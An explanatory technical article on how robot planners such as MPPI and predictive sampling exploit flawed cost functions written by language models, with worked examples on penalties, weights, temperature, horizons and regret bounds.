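# When a Robot's Online Optimizer Exploits a Flawed Cost Written by a Language Model

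## How does a robot come to act on a cost that a language model has just written?

Some robots use two programs to turn an instruction in ordinary language into motion. A large language model reads the instruction and writes a cost function, a formula that gives each possible motion a number, with lower numbers being better. While the robot is running, an online optimizer searches for the motion with the lowest number, and the motors carry it out. The method needs no recorded demonstrations or training for the task, so the robot can try a new request immediately. But if the formula omits or misweights something the person wanted, the optimizer can lower the number through unwanted contact, violent motion, a fall, or strain against a joint limit.

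"Open the drawer" is a convenient instruction to follow from start to finish. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave it to a simulated robot arm with a dexterous hand. The language model, GPT-4, returned a few lines of Python, of which two do the work. One calls for a small distance between the palm and the drawer handle. The other calls for the drawer's joint to reach the value 1, which stands for fully open. With the default weights that the researchers had chosen, those lines amount to the following cost:

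$$c = 5\,\lVert p_{\text{palm}} - p_{\text{handle}} \rVert^2 + 10\,(q_{\text{drawer}} - 1)^2$$

Each half of the sum is a residual term, which measures the gap between a quantity and its target. The weights, 5 and 10, set how much each gap counts relative to the other. With the palm 40 centimetres from the handle of a closed drawer, the cost is 5 × 0.16 + 10 = 10.8. Touching the handle lowers the cost to 10, and opening the drawer with the palm still on the handle lowers it to zero. The formula doesn't specify how to hook the fingers or which way to pull, so the optimizer has to find that by simulating many candidate motions and comparing their costs.

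### Language to Rewards: a form, a short program and a planner

Yu and colleagues split the translation from words to formula into two stages. In the motion description stage, GPT-4 fills in the numbers on a form, using general knowledge and a few hints. The form for a four-legged robot covers the height and tilt of the torso, the heading or turning speed, how high each foot should lift, and how often it should step. One hint is that the torso sits at about 0.3 metres on four feet and 0.65 metres when upright on two. The prompt also includes instructions to assume that the robot "is capable of doing anything" and that a good low-level controller will keep it balanced in any reasonable pose. Both assumptions probably discourage the model from considering the limits of the robot's balance and strength.

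In the reward coding stage, GPT-4 turns the completed form into calls to a short list of ready-made functions. When Yu and colleagues removed the form, the model often specified only that the drawer should be open and left out moving the hand to the handle. *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis* (Yu and Xia, 2023), Google's own account of the project, explains that the ready-made functions were used because language models still had difficulty writing a correct reward from scratch, and because a user would have had to understand the code to correct it.

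A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and Yu and colleagues write theirs as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a$ the action, $r_i$ a residual and $\psi_i$ the target inside it. For body height, the residual is $h - \psi$, actual height minus desired height. The function $n_i$ turns the residual into a number that is smallest when the residual is zero, and $w_i$ is the weight. The formulation lets the language model set both targets and weights. In the experiments, however, the researchers set default weights that gave the terms about the same magnitude, while the model chose the targets and could switch a term off by setting its weight to zero. The same instruction could still yield different costs. When asked to turn on a faucet, GPT-4 included a term for rotating the handle by 90 degrees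 in one sample and omitted it in another.

The finished formula, a weighted sum of residuals, goes to MuJoCo MPC, an open-source planner built on the physics simulator MuJoCo and introduced in *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022). *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* (2026) uses the same kind of cost. The planner simulates candidate motions from the robot's current state. Each simulated run is called a rollout, and the planner adds up its cost at every time step up to a time limit called the horizon. The robot executes only the start of the best plan found, and then the planner begins again from the robot's new state. This cycle is called model predictive control, or MPC.

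The robot acts and plans at the same time. One process keeps reading the current action from the plan and applying it, while another measures the state, improves the plan and swaps in the new version. Howell and colleagues note that the optimization only has to improve the plan at each pass, because the next pass starts from the last result. For the hand, Yu and colleagues used the simplest search method in the package, predictive sampling, which adds random noise to the current plan to make a batch of variants, simulates them all, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. For the four-legged robot, they used a method that uses the derivatives of the cost and produces smoother motion.

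In 2023, Yu and colleagues set 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the hand. For each task they had GPT-4 write ten rewards, and they ran each reward 50 times. Their main result was that the system reliably handled about 90 percent of the tasks, compared with 50 percent for a baseline in which the model could only call prewritten skills. They judged success by where things ended up. A lifted object had to stay above 0.4 metres for a second, and the drawer had to be fully open, so the robot would have passed even if it had torn the drawer open.

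A stronger language model alone is not enough to repeat that success on harder tasks. In *Objectives as Policies*, Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reran Language to Rewards with GPT-5.6 Sol on four simulated tabletop tasks that involve grasping, pushing and using one object to push another. The method succeeded in 11 of 40 trials.

### CoRAL: the model writes the whole function and then rewrites it

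*CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026) drops the list of ready-made terms and instead prompts GPT-4o to write a complete Python function that takes the current state and returns a cost. The model may include any term it can compute from the available positions, states and actions, and it sets every weight.

One published example shows how much this leaves to the model. A robot must pick up a cutting board that lies flat on a table, which its gripper can do only after pushing the board until the handle sticks out over the edge. The cost function computes a readiness score between 0 and 1 from how far the handle overhangs and how still the board is. As the score rises, weight shifts smoothly from the pushing terms to the picking terms. During the push, the function adds 22 to the cost for every moment without contact and penalizes the board for drifting sideways or turning. During the pick, it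 subtracts 32 for every metre of lift. The function also adds 0.001 times the squared size of the last action, but it has no term for how hard the gripper presses.

Three control layers act on such a function, at very different speeds:

- The language model works at about 1 Hz, alongside the planner. After a set number of failed attempts it receives the recent history and the source code of the failing cost, and it returns new code together with an explanation.
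- The planner replans at 10 Hz. Each time it simulates 256 candidate motions, each 32 steps long.
- Joint impedance control runs at 1 kHz. It makes the arm track the planner's targets while yielding somewhat, like a spring, when something pushes back.

At those rates the planner evaluates the written function roughly 82,000 times a second.

CoRAL's planner is MPPI, short for model predictive path integral control. Williams and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, developed the method and applied it to autonomous driving. Where predictive sampling keeps only the cheapest rollout, MPPI averages all of them and favors the cheap ones. One planning cycle runs as follows:

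1. Start from the previous plan $U_{\text{prev}}$, a sequence of actions up to the horizon.
2. Draw $K$ random disturbances $\delta U_k$ and add each one to the plan, which gives $K$ variants.
3. Simulate every variant from the robot's current state and total its cost, $S_k$.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks exponentially as its cost rises.
5. Add the weighted average of the disturbances to the plan, execute the first action, observe the new state and repeat.

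Steps 4 and 5 in symbols are

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-S_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-S_j/\lambda)}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = U_{\text{prev}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\delta U_k$$

These $w_k$ are weights on rollouts, not on cost terms, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. A small temperature concentrates the average near the lowest-cost motions, while a large one keeps the result close to what the planner would have done anyway (Honda, 2025, *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*). For example, if three rollouts have costs of 10, 11 and 14, their weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01 at $\lambda = 1$, and 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20 at $\lambda = 5$.

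A fixed temperature causes difficulty when a language model picks the numbers in the cost function. If the model wrote the same function with every term ten times larger, the three rollouts would have costs of 100, 110 and 140, and at $\lambda = 1$ the cheapest would take almost all the weight. Cicek and colleagues therefore recompute the temperature in every cycle so that the average always draws on the equivalent of about 51 of the 256 rollouts, or a fifth. Multiplying the whole cost by a constant then doesn't change the motion, though changing the size of one term relative to another still can.

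In simulation, CoRAL succeeded in 50 of 60 trials across six tasks, compared with 29 of 60 for the older Language to Rewards. On a physical arm, it succeeded in 46 of 60. CoRAL's advantage apparently came from being able to observe a cost fail and write another. With the revision loop switched off, it succeeded in 25 of 60 trials, slightly fewer than Language to Rewards, so the freedom to write the cost does not seem to explain the advantage.

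### How much the language model may write

Designers differ in how much of the cost they leave to the language model. In the narrowest arrangement, people fix the terms of the cost and the model only sets numbers within them. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses this arrangement for a simulated car steered by MPPI. If a passenger says, for example, "I am feeling dizzy", the model returns a preferred speed and small whole numbers for six weights, for terms such as lane keeping, speed tracking and sharp steering. The software rescales the weights by their average, so the model can change the balance between terms but not their overall size. One of the six weights governs collision risk, but the model cannot change a separate, very large penalty that applies once the probability of collision passes a threshold. The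 passenger reads a plain-language description of the change and has to confirm it before the car uses it.

Language to Rewards gives the model somewhat more freedom by also letting it choose which ready-made terms to combine. Similarly, in *Objectives as Policies*, the model assembles a sequence of stages from a library of twelve terms, and MPPI executes them with 1,000 rollouts, each extending 1.2 seconds ahead. Lu and colleagues add penalties that apply in every stage, whatever the model writes. These cover abrupt changes of control, joint speed, large contact forces, and the displacement of objects that the model did not list as ones to be moved.

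In CoRAL, the model writes the cost terms themselves. In *NARRATE*, Ismail, Arbues and colleagues (2024) also have the model write hard constraints, which the planned motion must satisfy regardless of its cost. By contrast, apart from limits on the control signals, Lu and colleagues handle forbidden states through soft penalties. These raise the cost of a state but still let the optimizer choose it if that lowers the other costs enough.

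Language models have so far failed more often on the first attempt when given more freedom in writing the cost. Lu and colleagues compared costs built from their library with costs that the same model wrote freely, before any feedback from simulation. The library costs succeeded in 20 of 40 trials and the free ones in 8. When the model reviewed its own draft first, successes rose to 26 and 14. Forty trials per condition is a small sample, but the gap is wide and appears with a 2026 model, so Yu and Xia's reason for predefining terms still applies.

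A library of terms, however, limits what the cost can express. In Language to Rewards, the terms for the simulated hand cover distances, heights, orientations and how far a joint is open, but not force or speed. If a user had asked for the drawer to be opened gently, the cost could not have reflected "gently".

### Misspecification and exploitation

The drawer cost is also an example of a misspecified cost, one that ranks some motions differently from the way the person giving the instruction would. The planner adds up the cost over time, and the drawer term adds 10 at every step while the drawer is shut. Other things being equal, yanking the drawer open in a quarter of a second therefore has a lower total cost than pulling it open slowly, though most people would prefer the slow pull. This follows from the arithmetic, and Yu and colleagues did not observe it.

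*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the idea a formal shape, following a definition that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. In terms of costs, let $C$ be the written cost and $C^*$ the cost that would match the person's own ranking. The two conflict if there are motions $a$ and $b$ for which

$$C(a) < C(b) \quad\text{but}\quad C^*(a) > C^*(b)$$

Nearly every written cost is misspecified in this sense. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which the 2026 paper restates, says that on a set of behaviors that vary continuously, two reward functions that each express some preference either rank all the behaviors identically or contradict each other on some of them. The theorem covers idealized problems with finitely many states, and it does not establish whether the contradiction occurs among the few hundred motions that a planner compares at a given moment.

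Exploitation is narrower. It occurs when the optimizer actually lowers the stated cost in a way that defeats the cost's purpose, as it would if it found and executed the yank. The word does not imply intention, because the planner ranks rollouts by their stated cost and the yank's is lower.

An optimizer can also exploit errors in the simulator, even when the cost is sound. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that researchers trained inside a learned simulator. In some failed attempts to pick up a cube, the gripper missed, but the simulator predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. Neither a better cost nor a better search would have helped. The researchers retrained the simulator on the failures and then retrained the planner, which raised success on the harder goals from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one simulator and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with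 another. Lu and colleagues had a related problem on hardware when a 3D-printed cup slipped out of grasps that their simulation had predicted would hold, probably because the friction values were wrong.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the exploitation of a faulty world model in the same way as the exploitation of a faulty reward, except that the reward stays fixed while two world models disagree about which behavior earns more of it. The paper also proves that whenever a faulty world model reverses the order of two behaviors, some faulty reward would have reversed the same pair in the true world. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a bad choice between two motions alone whether the cost formula or the physics model was at fault.

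In CoRAL, GPT-4o writes the cost and also uses the scene to estimate the mass and friction of the objects that the planner will simulate. For cutting boards weighing between 0.4 and 0.8 kilograms, its first mass estimates were off by 0.29 kilograms on average.

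## Why can the lowest-cost motion be one that nobody wanted?

An optimizer compares motions only by their cost. A motion that knocks something over can therefore have the lowest cost if it scores well enough on the other terms, and a violent motion can if no term measures violence. In both cases the optimizer has worked correctly. The search can also cause problems, because it tests a limited number of candidate motions and covers only a short time ahead.

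### A soft penalty only makes contact expensive

As an illustration with invented numbers, imagine a robot arm that has to reach a cup, with a vase in the way. The straight path costs 10 and touches the vase for three time steps. A detour costs 16 and touches nothing. If the cost function adds a penalty $w$ for every step in contact, the straight path is cheaper whenever

$$10 + 3w < 16, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < 2$$

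At a penalty of 1.9 the arm pushes through the vase, and at 2.1 it goes around. This threshold depends on the scene. If clutter raises the cost of the detour to 25, the penalty has to exceed 5. If the detour still costs 16 but the arm can swipe through the vase in a single step, the penalty has to exceed 6, because it is applied per step and so depends on how long the contact lasts, not how hard it is.

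A penalty produces the same lowest-cost motion as a hard constraint if it grows in proportion to the violation, its weight is above a certain threshold, and some motion satisfies the constraint. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this result from control engineering to buildings. When no motion satisfies the constraint, the optimizer minimizes the ordinary cost plus the weighted violation, and a larger weight brings the violation closer to its smallest possible value.

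*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) explains that the threshold is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly how much the rest of the cost would fall if the constraint were loosened by one unit. Its counterpart in the first vase example is 2, the saving of 6 divided by the three steps of contact.

Calculating the threshold in advance is hard. A weight that is safe everywhere has to exceed the largest multiplier over every state the system might start from, and *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) explains that engineers don't always have an explicit description of those states. The same paper notes that if the weight is too large, the optimizer can no longer numerically discern changes in the rest of the cost. None of the systems described so far has the language model calculate a threshold before it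 picks a weight.

Whether the arm stays within a limit also depends on the shape of the penalty. Suppose that reaching past the limit lowers the rest of the cost by 4 units per metre. With a proportional penalty, any weight above 4 keeps the arm behind the limit. With a squared penalty, the arm crosses the limit by the distance $d$ that minimizes $-4d + wd^2$, which is $d = 2/w$. A weight of 100 leaves a violation of 2 centimetres and a weight of 1,000 leaves one of 2 millimetres, but no finite weight removes it. Language to Rewards squares its residuals, so a limit expressed through one of its terms would be violated slightly whenever crossing it reduced another term.

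Costs written by people have produced this kind of trade in experiments. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Biased-MPPI*, had a wheeled robot drive toward a goal at about 2 metres per second and threw a box in front of it halfway there. At each time step, the cost was the distance to the goal, plus 100 if the robot was within half a metre of the box. An MPPI planner simulated 300 five-second candidate motions ten times a second. The candidates were all variations on the plan to keep driving, so once the box had landed, every one collided. The planner favored those that spent the least time in collision. The robot collided six times "over ten experiments". When the researchers added full braking as another candidate, it never collided.

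The main fault there was in the search. Braking had the lower cost, but the planner hadn't simulated it, so raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would have left it choosing among the same collisions. Simulating more motions of the same kind doesn't reliably help either. In simulated crossings of two vessels, the standard planner collided in 4 to 10 of 50 runs at each of five sample sizes, and collisions didn't fall steadily as the number of samples grew. More samples did help in a busier canal scene with four vessels, where collisions fell from 16 in 50 runs to between 3 and 6.

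Even so, the penalty of 100 was only a price. A robot driving at 2 metres per second gets 0.2 metres closer to a distant goal at every step. Over the 50 steps of the plan, its distance cost is therefore lower than that of a stationary robot by

$$0.2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 255$$

Clipping the edge of the forbidden zone for two steps adds 200 to the cost. That gives a lower total than waiting for the box to go away, although swerving clear of the zone would give a lower one still. This comparison follows from the published cost formula, and the experiment did not test it.

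Gomez Andreu, Martinez Cuenca and colleagues (2026) report this trade-off as a limitation of their own method, *FOCI*, which plans complete paths for legged robots, arms and drones before they move. FOCI imposes speed and acceleration limits as hard constraints, but it adds together the costs for overlapping obstacles, missing the goal and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The optimizer can therefore return a colliding path when the reduction in jerk cost outweighs the added collision cost, and occasionally it does.

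Longer paths make this worse because, in FOCI, a longer path of the same shape has higher jerk. Doubling a path's length while keeping its shape and travel time the same doubles the jerk and quadruples a squared jerk term. Weights that keep a robot clear of obstacles on a short path may then fail on a long one. As with the vase, a person who tests the weights in one scene learns little about the scene where they fail.

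### Effort that costs nothing

As in the drawer example, a cost that measures only the distance from a target gives the optimizer a reason to arrive early and no reason to arrive gently. Take a hand that has to move 0.5 metres and whose motors can accelerate it at up to 8 m/s². The fastest motion accelerates at the limit for half the distance and brakes at the limit for the rest:

$$T = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{8}} = 0.5\ \text{s}, \qquad v_{\text{peak}} = \frac{aT}{2} = 2\ \text{m/s}$$

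A person handing over a cup would take longer, perhaps two seconds. A smooth two-second, 0.5-metre motion, in which speed rises and falls along a parabola, peaks at 1.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.375 metres per second. The table compares the two motions under a cost that adds up the squared remaining distance over time.

| | Fastest motion | Smooth motion |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Peak speed | 2 m/s | 0.375 m/s |
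| Peak acceleration | 8 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| Squared distance, added up over time | 0.048 | 0.186 |
| Squared acceleration, added up over time | 32 | 0.375 |

When the cost counts only distance, the fast motion's cost is about a quarter of the smooth one's. Its peak kinetic energy is 28 times as high, which matters if a person's hand gets in the way, but no term in the cost measures energy.

The usual correction is an effort term, here a weight $w$ times the squared acceleration. The fast motion then costs $0.048 + 32w$ and the smooth one $0.186 + 0.375w$, so the smooth one has the lower cost once $w$ exceeds about 0.0044. With a weight of 0.001, the fast motion still has the lower cost, 0.080 against 0.186. A real optimizer can choose among many intermediate motions and would slow down gradually as the weight rose, but there too the code can include an effort term that is too small to matter.

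The effort weight in CoRAL's cutting-board cost is also 0.001, but the units differ from those in the example, so the threshold of 0.0044 doesn't apply. An action of size 1 adds only 0.001 to that cost, while moving the gripper one centimetre closer to the pushing point reduces it by up to 0.12, so the effort term can hardly be what restrains the arm. Cicek and colleagues also cap the size of each action in the planner, which restrains the arm whatever the cost function contains.

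Yu and colleagues ran into the problem of unpenalized effort when they moved from simulation to a physical arm. The planner had found fast, dexterous maneuvers that existing hardware could not perform. The researchers added a term that penalizes gripper speeds above 0.3 metres per second, joint speeds above a separate threshold, fast-moving objects, and any difference in speed between the gripper and an object close to it. The 2-metre-per-second motion in the table would be far over the gripper limit, and even the smooth one would briefly exceed it.

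Minimizing distance alone has a stranger consequence in an idealized case called Fuller's problem, which Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, restate with its solution. A point moves along a line, and the controller chooses its acceleration $u$:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt \quad\text{subject to}\quad \ddot{x} = u,\quad |u| \le 1$$

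From any starting state other than rest at the target, there is exactly one best solution. The acceleration is always at one of its two limits, and it switches between them infinitely many times in the finite time before the point comes to rest. Control theorists call this chattering. Each interval between switches is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, about 4.13 according to *Chattering Phenomenon in Quantum Optimal Control* (2022). If one interval lasts a second, the next four last about 0.24, 0.059, 0.014 and 0.003 seconds, and the point comes to rest 1.32 seconds after the start of the one-second interval.

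A robot cannot reverse its motors infinitely often. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) notes that a finite control frequency keeps the total amount of back-and-forth finite. A planner that chooses a new action every tenth of a second would produce only the first few reversals, and MPPI's averaging would probably soften those. But the robot would still accelerate fully and then brake fully, because that pattern minimizes the cost formula.

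*Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation control* (2013) addresses chattering by penalizing the control's total variation, the sum of the sizes of all its ups and downs. For a control that jumps between two limits, total variation is proportional to the number of jumps, so each jump adds to the penalty. Someone still has to think of including that term and choose its weight.

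### Weights are exchange rates between errors

Once a cost has several terms, their weights determine how much of one error the optimizer will accept to reduce another. The default weights for the four-legged robot in Language to Rewards make this easy to calculate. Foot height has a weight of 2 and sideways roll of the torso has a weight of 0.1, and both residuals are squared. A foot that is 0.1 metres too low therefore costs

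$$2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$$

while a torso that rolls by 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, costs

$$0.1 \times 0.3^2 = 0.009$$

Tilting adds less than half as much to the cost as leaving the foot too low. For several of the robot's cost terms, the next table lists the error that would add the same 0.02.

| Quantity | Default weight | Error that costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Foot height | 2 | 0.10 m |
| Torso height | 1.0 | 0.14 m |
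| Torso pitch (nose up or down) | 0.6 | 0.18 rad (10°) |
| Torso position on the floor | 0.3 | 0.26 m |
| Torso roll (leaning sideways) | 0.1 | 0.45 rad (26°) |
| Forward speed | 0.1 | 0.45 m/s |

These rates matter only when two goals conflict. If the leg can lift the foot by itself, the robot has no reason to lean. But suppose that the leg has reached its limit with the foot still 0.1 metres too low, and that leaning by $\varphi$ radians would raise the foot by $0.15\varphi$ metres. The optimizer then minimizes

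$$2\,(0.1 - 0.15\varphi)^2 + 0.1\,\varphi^2$$

The minimum is at $\varphi \approx 0.21$, a lean of 12 degrees, which raises the foot by only 3 centimetres. With a roll weight of 1 instead of 0.1, the robot would lean by less than 2 degrees. Squared terms tend to spread an error like this because the first few degrees of lean add almost nothing to the cost, so the optimizer uses them even when they achieve little.

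Whether a 12-degree lean is harmless depends on the robot's balance, and the cost has no separate term for balance. The planner's simulator would predict a fall, but the fall would raise the cost only through the terms for position, posture and speed. When the robot lies on its side, the roll term alone adds 0.1 × 1.57², or about 0.25, at each step. Standing upright one metre from the requested spot adds 0.3, though few owners would consider that worse than lying on its side.

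Yu and colleagues gave the terms about the same magnitude, which is a sensible way to keep one term from dominating the rest. But similar magnitudes don't make two errors equally acceptable to a person. The magnitudes also depend on units. Because the residual is squared, measuring foot height in centimetres instead of metres without changing the weight would multiply that term by 10,000. So a reader can't tell from the weights which errors the optimizer will allow without also knowing the units and typical size of each residual.

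### Scale and temperature in MPPI

Multiplying the whole cost by 10 changes nothing for an optimizer that simply picks the cheapest candidate, but it does change MPPI's exponential weights. The ratio between the weights of two rollouts, $a$ and $b$, is

$$\frac{w_a}{w_b} = \exp\!\left(\frac{S_b - S_a}{\lambda}\right)$$

At a temperature $\lambda$ of 1, a rollout whose cost is 1 lower than another's gets $e$ times the weight, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. If a language model writes the same cost function with every weight ten times larger, the ratio becomes $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. The two rollouts keep the same order, but the planner now effectively copies the lower-cost one, including any random noise it contained. If the cost function scores that rollout too low, the other rollouts have too little weight to offset the error. Dividing the original cost weights by 10 instead lowers the ratio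 to about 1.1 to 1, and the cost then has almost no effect on the plan.

This follows from the objective that MPPI minimizes. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora give it as the expected cost plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far the new distribution of actions departs from a reference distribution. A higher temperature $\lambda$ keeps the new distribution closer to the reference, and multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

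CoRAL's adaptive temperature removes this dependence. The planner sets it by the effective sample size, which expresses how many rollouts really contribute to the average:

$$\text{ESS}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i(\lambda)^2}$$

Here $W_i$ is the share of the total weight that rollout $i$ receives. If all 256 rollouts have equal shares, the effective sample size is 256, and if one rollout has all the weight, it is 1. The planner uses 25 steps of repeated halving to search for the temperature that brings the effective sample size to its target of about 51. Multiplying all costs by 10 doesn't change the motion, because the search settles on a temperature ten times higher and the factor cancels in $10S/(10\lambda)$, which leaves the shares the same.

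The cancellation works only when all terms are scaled by the same factor. Suppose that a gentle motion misses its target by one unit, and a rough motion reaches the target but makes one unit of unwanted contact. With a weight of 1 on missing and 2 on contact, the gentle motion costs 1 and the rough one 2. Multiplying both weights by 10 gives costs of 10 and 20, and the adaptive temperature absorbs the change. Multiplying only the first weight gives 10 and 2, so the rough motion now has the lower cost. The planner will still average over the equivalent of 51 rollouts, but most of the weight in that average will go to rough ones, because the temperature sets only how strongly the planner follows the ranking and can't correct it.

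An adaptive temperature can also weaken a penalty that the language model got right. Suppose 10 of the 256 rollouts avoid an obstacle and have a cost of 0, while the other 246 hit it and have a cost of 100. At a fixed temperature of 1, the colliding rollouts would have practically no influence. But to reach an effective size of 51, the search has to raise the temperature to about 34, where each colliding rollout gets 5.5 percent of the weight of a safe one. Together, the colliding rollouts then make up 57 percent of the average. Raising the penalty to a million would make no difference, because the temperature would rise with it. The formula used by Cicek and colleagues therefore implies that a very large penalty does not act as a prohibition in this planner, though they don't report such a case and frequent replanning may often prevent harm.

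Averaging has another weakness with either kind of temperature. If half of the good rollouts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can lead straight into it. That averaged motion wasn't among the rollouts the planner compared.

### A short horizon can spoil a correct cost

In the mechanisms so far, the cost differs from what people want or the search misses good candidates. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead can also misbehave, even when its cost matches people's wishes exactly. Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one, and each step spent there costs 1. Changing lanes takes three steps, which cost 2 each because the car has to straddle the lane line, and the steps after that cost nothing.

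| | Stay behind | Change lanes | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking 5 steps ahead | 5 | 6 | Stay behind |
| Looking 15 steps ahead | 15 | 6 | Change lanes |

Replanning doesn't solve the problem. At each new step, the planner makes the same five-step comparison and gets the same result, so the car never changes lanes. After 15 steps its total cost is 15, when changing lanes could have kept it to 6.

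Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, created nearly this situation in a driving simulator, with a planner that looked 5 steps ahead in a 15-step task. They treated one cost function as the true one and searched automatically for a different one for the planner to minimize, judging each candidate by the true cost of the whole drive. The best substitute penalized the car for staying in the center of its lane. No passenger cares about avoiding the center, but the penalty pushed the car to change lanes, and the true cost fell by 86 percent.

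A more conventional remedy is to add a learned estimate of the costs beyond the horizon. In the same scenario, this alone reduced the true cost by 60 percent, and combining the estimate with a substitute cost reduced it by 80 percent.

Short horizons were only one of four causes that Jain and colleagues examined. In a second scenario, the planner improved its plan by small adjustments and got stuck, so it never found the better plan of slowing down to let another car pass and free the lane. A substitute cost reduced the true cost by 24 percent, partly by lowering the penalty for collisions, which made the better plan easier to find. In a third, the planner committed to a lane too early because it didn't account for getting more information and replanning later. A substitute cost reduced the true cost by 49 percent in that scenario. The researchers also added simulated wind that the planner's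 model didn't include, and substitute costs compensated for that too.

The percentages come from a few hand-built driving scenes and are weak evidence about robot arms. In the third scenario, the substitute had to be fitted on at least five starting positions before it consistently beat the true cost from new ones. Still, the result suggests that a formula that faithfully states the person's wishes may not be the best one to give the planner. A language model could translate an instruction perfectly and still produce a poor motion, and a reviewer might reject a cost with a reduced collision penalty even if it worked better.

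The horizon also limits which physical harms the planner can take into account. *Objectives as Policies*, for example, uses a 1.2-second horizon, so if a push would make a stack of plates topple 1.5 seconds later, no penalty on toppling, however large, would count against the push when the planner chooses it.

### What theory guarantees

Researchers have studied the gap between a stated objective and a true one mostly for rewards that a computer learns from data. Their usual measure is regret: how much worse the chosen behavior is, by the true standard, than the best available one. The simplest guarantee needs no learning and applies to any cost function. Suppose that the written cost $C$ is never more than $\varepsilon$ away from the true cost $C^*$ for any motion under comparison. If the optimizer picks $a$ because $C(a) \le C(b)$, then for every alternative $b$

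$$C^*(a) \;\le\; C(a) + \varepsilon \;\le\; C(b) + \varepsilon \;\le\; C^*(b) + 2\varepsilon$$

The regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves a more general bound on the regret from optimizing one reward function when another is correct, based on a distance between the two.

The weak point is that $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst error, so a small average error does not help. In the example of the arm and the vase, suppose the written cost has no contact term, while the owner's cost adds 5 for every step in contact. The written cost is then exactly right for every motion that avoids the vase, but 15 too low for the straight path. If one candidate in a hundred takes the straight path and the rest avoid the vase, the average error is only 0.15. The optimizer still picks the straight path, because its written cost is 10 and the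 detour's is 16. By the owner's standard, the straight path costs 25 and the detour 16, so the regret is 9.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a matching result for systems that draw $N$ samples and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. Its upper bound on regret grows with the largest error in the reward estimate. Predictive sampling also keeps the best-scoring sample in a batch, so the two methods are fairly similar.

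For learned rewards, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that some of this regret is unavoidable in the worst case. Whatever learning method one uses, some true reward forces a regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. In this formula $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains even in the best reward function the learner could choose, and $C$ describes how poorly the data cover the behavior that the optimizer might select. With an error of 0.0001 and a coverage factor of 100, the square root is 0.1, a thousand times the error itself. The theorem shows that a small error can coexist with a much larger regret. It doesn't show that this is typical, since it concerns the least favorable true reward.

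The possible exploitation also depends on how far the optimizer can move from its starting behavior. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers the largest overestimate that an optimizer could exploit within a given distance. If the error grows no faster than some known function of that distance, then limiting the distance limits the possible exploitation. The paper describes this largest overestimate as a measure of capacity and does not predict what a particular optimizer will find. For a robot, the counterpart would be a planner that samples only small changes to a safe plan. But such a planner could miss the safe motion in the thrown-box example, which was far from the current plan.

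Only part of this theory applies to costs that a language model writes. The $2\varepsilon$ bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on where the cost came from. Average accuracy is still not enough, because an optimizer selects the motions whose cost is too low. The statistical results transfer less well. A written cost has no training set for the task at hand, so it has no measured training error or coverage factor, and collecting more data wouldn't correct for a term that the model left out. However, a person can read a written cost and sometimes spot the missing term, which is rarely possible with a learned reward stored in a neural network.

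Even the simple bound requires a value for $\varepsilon$, and finding one takes some knowledge of the true cost. Nobody has written that cost down, because anyone with a complete formula for what the person wants wouldn't need the language model's version.

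## What mistakes do language models make when they write costs?

Language models make five main kinds of mistake when they write costs. They omit terms, give terms unbalanced weights, set wrong targets or signs, reward something without limit, and write wrong conditions for moving from one stage of a task to the next. Most published examples come from Language to Rewards and CoRAL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models wrote rewards for training robots in simulation, not for an online optimizer, but the rewards are built much like costs, and the paper prints several faulty ones.

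| Mistake | Costs for an online optimizer | Rewards for training |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted term | Language to Rewards: no term brings the hand to the faucet | None found |
| Unbalanced weights | CoRAL: distance has 1,000 times the weight of contact | Standing still can earn more than clumsy walking |
| Wrong target | Language to Rewards: a user had to correct a moonwalk (probable case) | Forward speed may be measured in the wrong direction |
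| Wrong sign | None found | None found |
| Unbounded reward | CoRAL: lifting earns a reward without a cap, but no reported failure | Speed earns a reward without a cap, but no failure traced to it |
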